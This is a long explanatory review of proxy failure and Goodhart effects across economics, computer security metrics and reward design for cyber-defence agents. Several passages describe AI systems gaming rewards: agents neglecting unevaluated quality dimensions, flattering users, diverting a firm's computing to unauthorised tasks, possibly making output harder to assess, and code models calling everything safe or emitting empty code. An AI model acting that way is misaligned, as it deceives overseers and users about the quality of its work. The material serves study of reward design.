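In the example, ideal loss is $6.64 - 4.25$, or about 2.40. Actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Ideal loss is also the most value anyone should give up to find and maximise the goal itself instead of the proxy. Someone at (2, 2) who can measure beauty by giving up 1 unit of value should do so, even though maximising happiness alone would be an improvement. These calculations need a numerical scale. Neth doubts that the usual remedies avoid the problem, since most require knowledge of the goal that people lack.

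A proxy can also count every feature but give some of them the wrong weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade those things off differently. A state is efficient if no feasible change can improve one feature without lowering another. They prove that maximising some proxy of this kind leads to a goal value of $\eta$ or less exactly when some efficient state has a goal value of $\eta$ or less. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

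The theorem proves that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely they are. In Neth's example, optimising the proxy $19x + y$ drives beauty to zero even though the proxy includes it. With $2x + y$, which gives beauty half its proper weight relative to happiness, the goal ends at 6.47. The ideal loss is 0.17 instead of 2.40, so even a weight this rough prevents most of the damage.

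### Paying people for part of a job

Economists had already studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

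In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Suppose that how tiring the work is depends only on the agent's total effort, not on how it is divided. The agent then puts effort wherever it earns the most, so any bonus for a measured task draws effort away from a task that earns no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous and careful, and the job is worthless without that care. They prove that the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. In a similar model by Baker, the best incentives are also weaker when the performance measure is imperfect.

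The result changes if work on one task makes another easier. For example, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has the same exception, since the harm depends on competition for resources. When tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest assigning the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

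A fixed wage works in this model because people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. A reinforcement learning agent that received the same reward for everything would learn nothing from it, so developers cannot copy the fixed wage directly. They can, however, weaken the reward if the system has already learned some of the desired behaviour another way.

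### AI agents under a finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI agents. An agent's output has $N$ dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns to each. It behaves as if it gave dimension $i$ the weight

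$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives dimension $i$, and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, which is zero for anything the evaluation omits. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, describes how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's goal.

Wang and Huang prove that, if every dimension gets some effort, the unevaluated ones get less than the designer would choose. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with $r = w = 1$. If $\lambda$ is one half, the agent splits its effort 80/20 instead of 50/50, and total quality is about 5 percent below the best possible. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the unevaluated dimension gets almost nothing and the shortfall approaches 29 percent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is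 the extreme case, in which the agent gives no weight to the parts of the goal that the proxy leaves out.

To predict these distortions before deployment, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, and suggest estimating $r_i$ from how a reward model's score changes with each dimension. If human raters cannot easily tell pleasing answers from correct ones, for example, the reward will give user satisfaction too much weight and the agent will flatter its users.

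Even when effort is equally productive on every dimension, an evaluated dimension with an index above 1 can get too little effort, contrary to their claim that it gets too much. Suppose three equally important dimensions have the same square-root returns, $\lambda$ is one half, and the evaluation weights are 1.2, 5 and 0. The dimension with a weight of 1.2 has an index of 1.1 but gets only 12 percent of the effort instead of a third, because most of it goes to the dimension with a weight of 5. The index is useful only for comparing dimensions with each other. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) implements a different version, which scores each dimension by how poorly a set of evaluation tests covers it relative to the best-covered one.

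Giving an agent more tools adds dimensions to evaluate. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of tool pairs can go wrong in ways that neither tool does alone. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions evaluated falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking must become more severe without limit, but their proof does not establish this, because the unevaluated dimensions may be numerous and still matter little to the designer.

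A single evaluator could instead judge the agent's work as a whole. Wang and Huang object that one score gives only one dimension of feedback, but their model also expresses the designer's goal as one number, a weighted sum of every quality dimension. An agent trained on a score with the same weights would not neglect any dimension, so the number of scores matters less than which qualities affect them and how strongly.

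An agent may also spend resources on something that has no value to its owner. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between profitable work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. If it diverts any capacity, it continues until the business income lost on the last unit equals the agent's gain from the higher score.

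### Uncertainty and adversaries

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected value, which preserves the theorem but ignores how features vary together. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. Their expected performance is the same whether their failures are independent or always coincide, but they fail together 0.01 percent of the time in the first case and 1 percent in the second. People may care a great deal about that difference.

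The model also assumes that only the optimiser changes the world. In practice, as Neth notes, a natural disaster or a hostile person can set back the goal even while work on the proxy is doing some good, which makes it harder to tell whether the proxy is failing. Outside events may also keep an uncounted feature from falling to its minimum, but nobody can rely on that.

Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent beyond some level of capability would divert effort from useful work to making its output harder to assess. They offer only a partial argument for this.

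Adversaries can also make neglect more harmful than these calculations show. Neth's proxy loss measures a neglected feature by its contribution to the goal and doesn't account for anyone trying to exploit the neglect. If a company stops checking one of its servers, an attacker can search for that server and use it to reach the others, so a small reduction in checking can expose the whole network.

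## Security metrics as stand-ins for resistance to attack

Computer security aims to stop attackers from stealing data, taking over accounts or disrupting a service. An attacker needs only one way in and can choose the easiest, so an average across entry points can look good even when security is poor. If a network has 100 entry points and each independently withstands a particular attacker 99 percent of the time, all of them hold only 37 percent of the time.

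### Why nobody can observe security

A breach can be observed, but no observation can show that a system will never be breached, because a system with no known flaw may still have one that nobody has found. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies this to the warning that someone will guess a six-character password. The warning has no deadline, so no number of years without incident can disprove it. Herley used such a password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, which does not prove that the password was secure either.

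One successful attack shows that a defence is insufficient. Showing that a defence is unnecessary would require finding a system that is secure without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that new attacks can add items to the list of recommended defences, but no observation can remove one. The list can therefore grow until it is impossible to follow. For example, someone with 100 accounts who gave each its own random 40-bit password would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

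Comparing people who use a defence with people who don't may not show whether it helps. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats, for example, have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference. Herley's partial answer is to state in advance the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference then would count against it.

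Security metrics mostly measure something observable today, such as how many guesses a password withstands. If security means withstanding guesses, a password that withstands more of them is more secure by definition, but it prevents harm only if attackers try to guess it.

### Passwords that satisfy the rules

For years, many governments and companies based their password policies on an estimate of guessing difficulty from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The estimate was in bits of entropy, where $b$ bits correspond to a random choice among $2^b$ equally likely passwords. Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), quote the rule:

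- The first character counts for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, each of the 9th to 20th for 1.5, and each later one for 1.
- A policy that requires both capitals and non-alphabetic characters earns 6 more bits.
- Checking passwords against an extensive dictionary earns up to another 6.

"Password1" has nine characters, including a capital and a digit. Under a policy that requires these but has no dictionary check, the estimate is

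$$4 + (7 \times 2) + 1.5 + 6 = 25.5 \text{ bits}$$

The estimate for "Password1" is equivalent to a random choice among about 47 million passwords. Plain "password" gets 18 bits, or about 262,000 possibilities, so the capital and the digit supposedly make an attacker's task 181 times harder. Weir and colleagues mention some confusion over whether the bonus for a capital and a digit also required a symbol. If it did, "Password1!" would have qualified and scored 27 bits.

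People add the required characters in predictable ways. Weir and colleagues studied over 32 million passwords that an attacker had stolen from RockYou, a maker of social-network applications, and posted online. Among passwords of seven or more characters that combined digits with other characters, 77 percent had the digits at the end. In passwords with a capital, 89 percent of seven-letter strings were all capitals or had only the first letter capitalized. An attacker who knows these habits can try the likely variants first.

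To test the NIST estimate, the researchers ranked five million of the stolen passwords by popularity and tried them in that order against a separate million. At the lower of two security levels, NIST accepted a 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1 percent) chance that an attacker would succeed. If the estimate was $b$ bits, a service could therefore allow $2^b/1024$ guesses.

| Minimum length | NIST estimate | Guesses allowed | Passwords cracked |
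|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% |

The attack succeeded between 33 and 74 times as often as NIST's target. Its success rate mostly rose with the estimate, because a higher estimate allowed the attacker more guesses than the longer passwords could withstand. These figures leave out the dictionary check that NIST called for. Even after the researchers banned the 50,000 most common passwords, the attack cracked 0.85 percent of passwords within the permitted guesses, nearly nine times the target.

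The estimate was also too pessimistic about stronger passwords. It implied that 65,536 guesses would crack every password under a seven-character policy, but 50,000 guesses cracked only about a quarter. Attackers find the popular passwords quickly and then slow down, whereas the NIST calculation treats all passwords as equally likely. Weir and colleagues conclude that no change to the points per character could fix this.

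NIST has since abandoned the approach. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services to require mixtures of character types. They require at least 15 characters when a password alone protects an account, or eight when the user also needs a second form of proof. The appendix *Strength of Passwords* attributes the ban to users responding to such rules "in very predictable ways". Its example is someone who would have chosen "password" and instead chooses "Password1". The appendix recommends comparing new passwords with a list of common ones and limiting the rate of guesses. It also notes that phishing and keystroke-recording software work equally well against simple and complex passwords, so even a perfect measure of guessing difficulty would cover only some attacks.

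In the RockYou data, passwords with capital letters tended to be stronger. An attack on these passwords started well but soon slowed down. RockYou had no uniform password policy, so many of these users had presumably chosen to add a capital. They also used symbols more than twice as often as other users, which suggests that they took more care in general. Requiring capitals does not make everyone careful, so the correlation may not hold under such a rule.

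### Click rates and the choice of email

A phishing email tricks its recipient into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. Many employers send staff harmless imitations and record the percentage who click. They want staff to resist real attackers, but the easiest way to lower the click rate is to send a less convincing email.

At UC San Diego Health, 19,789 staff received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the click rates for the ten emails used. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Rates differed widely even between emails on similar subjects, as only 7.6 percent clicked on a message about enrolling for benefits.

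The study randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to none. Staff in the training groups saw a training page whenever they clicked. Their click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Switching from the vacation email to the password email changed the rate by 29 points, 17 times as much. A manager who trained everyone and then sent an easier email could mistake the resulting drop in clicks for an effect of the training. To detect the mistake, the manager would need an untrained group that received the same email.

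*Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021), a review of ways to measure such training, lists the Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to detect. Reporting this rating with the click rate would make comparisons fairer if the rating captured differences as large as those between the vacation and benefits emails.

Employees who click on a simulated phishing email are usually given training, which can backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails, and a random half saw a voluntary training page after falling for one. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The researchers suggest that the training may have given staff a false sense that the company was protecting them.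 They limit their conclusion to this way of delivering voluntary training, which they say is common.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing 4,554 employees with three imitation phishing emails over six weeks. This time training reduced later failures, but a notice warning of consequences worked at least as well, and employees rarely read the training material. The benefit apparently came from the reminder to be careful. A click rate measured soon after such a reminder may therefore reflect temporary vigilance rather than a lasting ability to recognise phishing.

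The average click rate also does not show how exposed an organisation becomes when an attacker keeps trying. In the 15-month study, employees clicked on 5.7 percent of the emails, but 32 percent of employees clicked at least once. At UC San Diego Health, the share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 percent in the first month to 56 percent by the eighth. If each recipient has an independent 5 percent chance of clicking, an attacker who emails 100 people has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one click. Reducing each recipient's chance to 2 percent lowers this only to 87 percent.

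Although a click alone is not a breach, it can come close to one. In the 15-month study, 73 percent of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password.

### Patches that stop only the known attack

A patch is a code change meant to fix a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A common test is to repeat the attack that demonstrated the flaw and accept the patch if the attack no longer works. A patch can pass this test by blocking that one attack without fixing the flaw. In *SoK*, a survey of automatic repair, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) call a patch plausible if it has passed its security checks but may not have fixed the vulnerability.

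*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI-written patch that stops one attack leaves the same vulnerability open to another, using 101 known vulnerabilities. One AI agent produced a working attack, and a second changed the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the vulnerability in the patched program, and succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with models from other developers, the rate ranged from 31 to 47 percent across the four models.

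The 41 percent is an upper limit on how often the agent found a substantially different attack, because the system checked that each new attack worked but not that it differed more than superficially. The agent also had a limited number of attempts, so some of the patches it failed to defeat may still have gaps.

The researchers tested the final patches with separate, handwritten attacks that the agents never saw. The official patches blocked all of these attacks. AI patches written in a single pass, from only a description of the flaw, blocked 78 percent on average. This rose to 85 percent when the agents had to block every new attack they found.

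An existing repair system, LoopRepair, did much worse on this test than on its own check, which ran each patch against a single input that had crashed the program. Its patches passed that check for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, but they blocked every handwritten attack for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities that Iranmanesh and colleagues could score.

Human developers also write incomplete patches. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers demonstrated an attack that still worked after the official patch. That share is not an estimate of how often patches fail in general. Developers later fixed 14 of the 40, in one case nine and a half years after the original patch. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), cites a finding that about 7 percent of security patches do not fully fix the vulnerability and another 5 percent introduce new ones.

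### High scores from counting words

Researchers also measure how well machine learning systems find vulnerabilities. Most give a model one function, a named block of code that does a particular job, and ask whether the code is vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found this kind of test in 88 percent of 81 papers that leading journals and conferences published from 2020 to 2024.

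A single function often does not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives will crash if the number is zero, but it is safe if the rest of the program never sends it a zero. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled as vulnerable. Only 151 were, and to confirm each of these the researchers had to look at code or conditions outside the function. They also took 90 functions labelled as secure and, for 82 of them, described a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

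They trained a simple model only on how often each word appeared in the code, to see whether it could score well anyway. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. The last column is calculated from the proportion of functions that each dataset labels as vulnerable.

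| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts alone | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The evidence is strongest for BigVul, where word counts come close to the best model. Only 39 percent of the BigVul "vulnerable" labels in the researchers' sample were correct. If that sample is representative, a perfect detector of real vulnerabilities would score at most about 0.56, because every wrong label it did not reproduce would count as an error. A model could therefore score 0.96 only by predicting the labels, including the wrong ones.

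The Devign scores are harder to interpret because flagging every function as vulnerable scores higher than using word counts. On DiverseVul, word counts are almost useless, so the best model must be using something else. Risse and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that the leading models rely on such shortcuts. A function without its context is still some evidence, because some code is riskier than other code and a model could learn to recognise it. But the score does not show whether a model has that skill or is familiar with the dataset's vocabulary.

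Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector could instead produce a test case that exploits the vulnerability in the real program. The attacking agent in Iranmanesh and colleagues' experiment had to do this, and a model could not do it by counting words.

### Where the metrics are useful

The labour and money needed to check patches are a good reason to use a proxy in security. Hu and colleagues report that the main US vulnerability database added 30,927 entries in 2023. Experts can usually tell whether a patch fixes the underlying flaw, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that this takes too much labour for backlogs of that size. More thorough automatic checking is also more expensive. Iranmanesh and colleagues' full procedure cost an average of \$2.09 per vulnerability, compared with \$0.45 for a single attempt at a patch.

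Failing an easy-to-run test can also be reliable evidence of weakness. If the known attack still works, the patch has failed, and a password on a list of the most common ones is weak. Iranmanesh and colleagues kept the known attack as the first test that every patch had to pass, though passing it does not prove that the flaw is gone.

Some simple measures do track risk. In Weir and colleagues' experiment, 50,000 guesses cracked over 25 percent of passwords with at least seven characters, but only about 14 percent of those with at least ten. The researchers warn that people who choose long passwords voluntarily may be more careful in other ways, so requiring a minimum length might help less than these figures suggest. A longer minimum still helped, though, when they compared only passwords containing a digit.

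Click rates are informative when randomly chosen groups receive the same emails, because the difficulty of the emails then affects every group equally. In the 15-month study, one third of the employees saw no warnings on the imitations and clicked 3,964 times. Another third saw a short warning and clicked 1,427 times, and the rest saw a detailed warning and clicked 1,289 times. The claim that warnings reduce clicks is testable, as Herley asks, because equal numbers of clicks would have counted against it.

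In the same study, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it quickly enough for the company to detect a new phishing campaign within minutes. The time to the first report may be a better measure of resistance than the click rate, because the security team can start blocking the emails after a single report, while even a low click rate may include the one click an attacker needs.

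## Security metrics used as reward functions

Researchers in autonomous cyber defence train AI agents to protect computer networks, often using a security metric directly as the reward. The agents learn by trial and error in simulators, because doing so on a working network would cause too much damage.

### What the points imply

A typical simulator contains a network of computers, or hosts, and an attacker with a programmed strategy. On each turn, the defending agent receives partial information about the network, picks an action and gets a reward. It can scan for intruders, set up a decoy or restore a host to a known clean state. Restoring a host removes the attacker but disrupts the host's work, so the simulator described in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) penalises this action.

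As an example of a dense reward, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for doing nothing. These numbers set exchange rates between things with no common unit. If the −2 applies on every turn that the attacker holds a host, they imply the following:

- Restoring a host costs 1.1 points more than doing nothing, so it pays only if it prevents more than 0.55 turns of compromise on average.
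- If an intruder would otherwise stay for one more turn, the agent should restore a suspicious host only when the chance of a compromise is above 55 percent. If the intruder would stay for ten turns, 5.5 percent is enough.
- Twenty turns of doing nothing make up for one turn with one compromised host.

A receptionist's laptop also counts as much as the server that runs a factory.

The popular simulator CAGE 2 does distinguish between hosts. Its network has a user section, an enterprise section and an operational section, and the attacker has to work through the first two to reach a key server in the third. The standard reward is:

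| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Compromised user host, per turn | −0.1 |
| Compromised operational host, per turn | −0.1 |
| Compromised enterprise host, per turn | −1 |
| Compromised key server, per turn | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the key server | −10 |
| Defender restores any host | −1 |

Restoring a user host therefore incurs the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten turns. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, argue that this discourages agents from clearing user hosts, even though the attacker needs those hosts to advance. They also note that an operational host carries no greater penalty than a user host, despite being closer to the server.

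In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found a more basic fault in the original CAGE 2 software: only some kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. They corrected this and other bugs, and built a faster version called MiniCAGE.

### Compromises that disappear within a turn

In these simulators, the attacker and defender move one after the other, and the reward is calculated at the end of the turn. If the attacker moves first, it can take over a host and lose it before the turn ends. The agent then gets the same reward as if nothing had happened, although a real intruder might have copied files in the meantime.

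Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised nodes, their general term for hosts, both during the turn and at the end of it. Their ground-truth score for turn $t$ is the larger count:

$$\mathrm{Score}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{during}},\, m_t^{\text{end}})$$

If the attacker holds three nodes during the turn and the defender then restores one, the score is 3, while the usual count is 2. Lower scores are better. Because the score does not depend on the training reward, it can be used to compare agents trained on different rewards.

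In one set of experiments where the attacker moved first, the best agents earned the maximum 100 points for ending turns with a clean network. Their ground-truth score was 0.90, because the attacker had held a node during 90 percent of turns. No defender could have done better, since the attacker struck on 90 percent of turns and always succeeded. But someone who saw only the reward would have thought the attacker never got in.

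### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues used the score to compare three sparse rewards with two dense ones.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user section |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the key server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
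| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | Standard CAGE 2 reward |

Yawning Titan is a simple simulator, which was set up for the tests as a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. Its own reward is stranger than the complex dense version tested. Among other terms, it gives +0.5 for doing nothing and penalises compromised nodes only when they exceed 30 percent of the network. On those terms alone, a defender with 50 nodes could lose 15 without penalty and collect half a point per turn for doing nothing.

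The researchers trained agents with the attacker moving first, with the defender moving first, and with a random order in which the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. For each combination of reward, network size and order, they ran the training 25 times and tested each resulting agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 turns. These are the average numbers of compromised nodes when the defender could use decoys:

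| Reward | All networks | 95% interval | 50-node network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 | 16.06 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 | 26.76 |

The intervals for the two best rewards overlap, but both did much better than the dense rewards. The differences come mainly from the larger networks. With two nodes, every reward except the sparse negative one averaged between 0.60 and 0.98.

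The sparse negative reward fails partly because a defender of 50 nodes can lose 49 without a penalty. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward earned an average of 0.0, the maximum, with an average of 9.3 nodes compromised. Bates and colleagues emphasise that the penalty also becomes rarer as the agent improves, which leaves it less to learn from.

The sparse positive reward avoids this because every episode starts with a clean network, so even an untrained defender begins in the state that earns the reward and only has to learn to stay there.

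### Why the dense rewards did worse

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards can bias agents towards worse strategies. Their Yawning Titan figures suggest instead that, at least when the attacker moves first, the agents failed to learn the strategy that the dense negative reward scored highest. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored a node on every turn and ended every turn with a clean network. That behaviour would have earned 0, the maximum, under the dense negative reward, but agents trained on that reward averaged −493.

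The same is true of the complex dense reward. Restoring a node on all 100 turns loses 50 points, while the agents trained on that reward averaged −658. Both dense rewards gave the better policy a higher score, but training failed to find it. This is a failure of learning rather than a case of Goodhart's law, since the agents scored badly even on the measure they were trained to maximise.

One possible cause is the size of the penalties. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added constants to the sparse positive reward, which should not change the best policy. PPO, their standard training algorithm, at first learned badly from some of the shifted rewards because large errors in predicting future reward outweighed policy improvement during training. After they separated reward prediction from the policy and adjusted the algorithm's settings, the shifts made little difference in most cases.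 The dense rewards produce large negative totals, so training on them may have had the same problem.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because sparse rewards also did better on average with a second algorithm, DQN. It averaged 1.12 compromised nodes with the sparse positive-negative reward and 1.48 with the sparse positive reward, compared with 3.80 with the dense negative reward and 5.44 with the complex dense reward. Whether the rewards are positive doesn't seem to matter either, since giving +1 for each clean node worked about as badly as giving −1 for each compromised node.

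Sparse rewards also have to be attainable. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier study that compared three rewards in Yawning Titan, found a setting where the dense reward performed best. The defender moved first and had no decoys, so a turn could end with a clean network only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10 percent of the time.

| Nodes | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
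|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

With decoys, the defender could block the attack in advance, and the sparse positive reward performed best at every size. The value of a sparse reward therefore depends on the agent's available actions as well as on what the reward describes. In the later study, Bates and colleagues write that a sparse reward was also best in every Yawning Titan configuration with DQN, but their results include another exception. When the defender moved first, the dense negative reward averaged fewer compromised nodes (0.77) than the two best sparse rewards (1.25 and 2.12).

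Agents performed worse under every reward function when turn order was random. In the 50-node network, even agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward left an average of 18 nodes compromised, although the best run had fewer than one. An agent that looks reliable when it always moves second may depend on that advantage.

The evidence that sparse rewards make training more reliable is also mixed. Bates and colleagues report much smaller fluctuations during training with sparse rewards, but the rewards they compared have very different ranges, and the formula they give does not adjust for this. On an adjusted measure of how much separate runs differ, the sparse positive and dense negative rewards both score 0.12.

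### A better average and a worse worst case

MiniCAGE is a harder test, with 13 hosts and 145 possible actions. The attacker knows part of the network and takes the shortest route to the key server.

| Result | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard reward | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compromised hosts | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.77 |
| Average in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
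| Disruptions of the key server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 4.93 |
| Privileged access to the key server per episode | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 | 11.55 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 | 2.25 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but only by 0.12 hosts, and its 95 percent interval (1.24 to 1.34) overlaps that of the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51). Its worst results are about 50 percent worse than the standard reward's, and the attacker disrupts the key server about nine times as often. With DQN, the sparse positive reward also had a slightly better average and a worse worst case. These results weaken the claim that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies, though the evidence for it in Yawning Titan is much stronger.

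The two groups of agents defended different parts of the network. Those trained on the sparse positive reward kept the attacker mostly among the user hosts and used 63 of their 66 restores per episode there. Those trained on the standard reward used 57 of their 86 restores per episode on enterprise hosts, as that reward's exchange rates would suggest. They often let the attacker into the key server but almost always stopped it from doing any damage there.

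Bates and colleagues suggest that sacrificing enterprise hosts to keep the attacker stuck near its target might be the best way to protect the server if nothing else matters, but they consider this untenable in practice. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what the organisation needs. A factory that must keep one machine running might prefer the standard agents, while a hospital with confidential records on the same server would have good reason to worry about eight intrusions per episode.

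On the standard CAGE 2 reward, the sparse positive agents average −1.37 per turn, compared with −0.99 for agents trained on that reward, though the sparse positive agents have the better median. The researchers attribute the lower average to more frequent disruption of the server. But each disruption loses 10 points, so 0.25 extra disruptions per episode account for only 2.5 points of the 38-point gap, leaving most of it unexplained.

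### Counting compromised nodes is also a proxy

The ground-truth score records what happened in the simulator more accurately, but it does not capture everything a defender wants. It weights every host equally, so an agent can improve its score by protecting several laptops instead of the key server. This is why agents trained with the sparse positive reward can do better on the score in MiniCAGE but worse on disruption.

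The score also leaves out the disruption that defensive actions cause. Bates and colleagues observe that sparse rewards led to fewer restores in MiniCAGE, even though restores were not penalised. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a node on all 100 turns, compared with 81 for the complex dense agents. In a real network, a computer that is constantly being restored is of little use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this kind of loss, in which optimising a measure harms whatever it leaves out.

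Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating ordinary users, because a defender trained without them may learn to protect the network by disrupting normal traffic. They also advise designers to justify each reward by the purpose of the defence and to prefer sparse rewards for states that the agent can reach. Their guidelines draw on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. Several of the same researchers ran the experiments above, and the guidelines cite those experiments for the advice on sparse rewards, so the experiments are not independent support for that advice.

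The guidelines also cite Goodhart's law as a reason not to judge an agent by its average reward alone. Evaluators should also examine which hosts the attacker reaches, what kind of attack it uses and where the defender acts. In the MiniCAGE results, for example, the sparse positive and standard rewards have similar averages but lead to very different behaviour.

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not take turns and may adapt to the defence. The ground-truth score also cannot be calculated on a working network, because it needs information that only a simulator can provide. They do not claim that sparse rewards are always better, because many tasks do not begin in the goal state. They also leave open whether potential-based shaping, which adds guidance without changing the best policy, could work when the defender sees only part of the network.

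### Rewards for finding and avoiding vulnerabilities

Developers also train language models to find flaws in code, and the simplest reward is +1 for a correct yes-or-no verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, tested this reward on a small model already trained on worked examples. The model got worse, which they attribute to rewarding lucky guesses along with sound analysis.

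Requiring the model to name the right type of vulnerability made things even worse. The data paired each vulnerable piece of code with its patched version, so "safe" was correct half the time. Naming the type was much harder, and the model learned to call nearly everything safe.

Li and colleagues also checked 400 of the original model's answers about vulnerable code. The model correctly classified the code as vulnerable in 138 cases but identified the right type of vulnerability in only 16, and nine of those 16 answers relied on unrelated reasoning. About eight other answers gave the wrong type but the right cause. The model therefore identified the actual flaw in only about 15 of the 138 cases, or 11 percent.

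Rewards based on the cause of the flaw worked better. A second language model compared each explanation with the official description of the flaw and its patch. With a more detailed version of this reward, the trained model classified both members correctly in 21 percent of pairs, up from 15 percent after the worked examples alone. The choice of judge matters, because one candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, accepted 59 wrong answers in a sample of 400, while the judge the researchers chose made one error.

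Models can earn a security reward without writing useful code. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that empty code would always count as safe. An earlier training method raised one model's safety rate from 64 to 77 percent on a standard test, but the model's score for working code fell from 36 to 14 percent.

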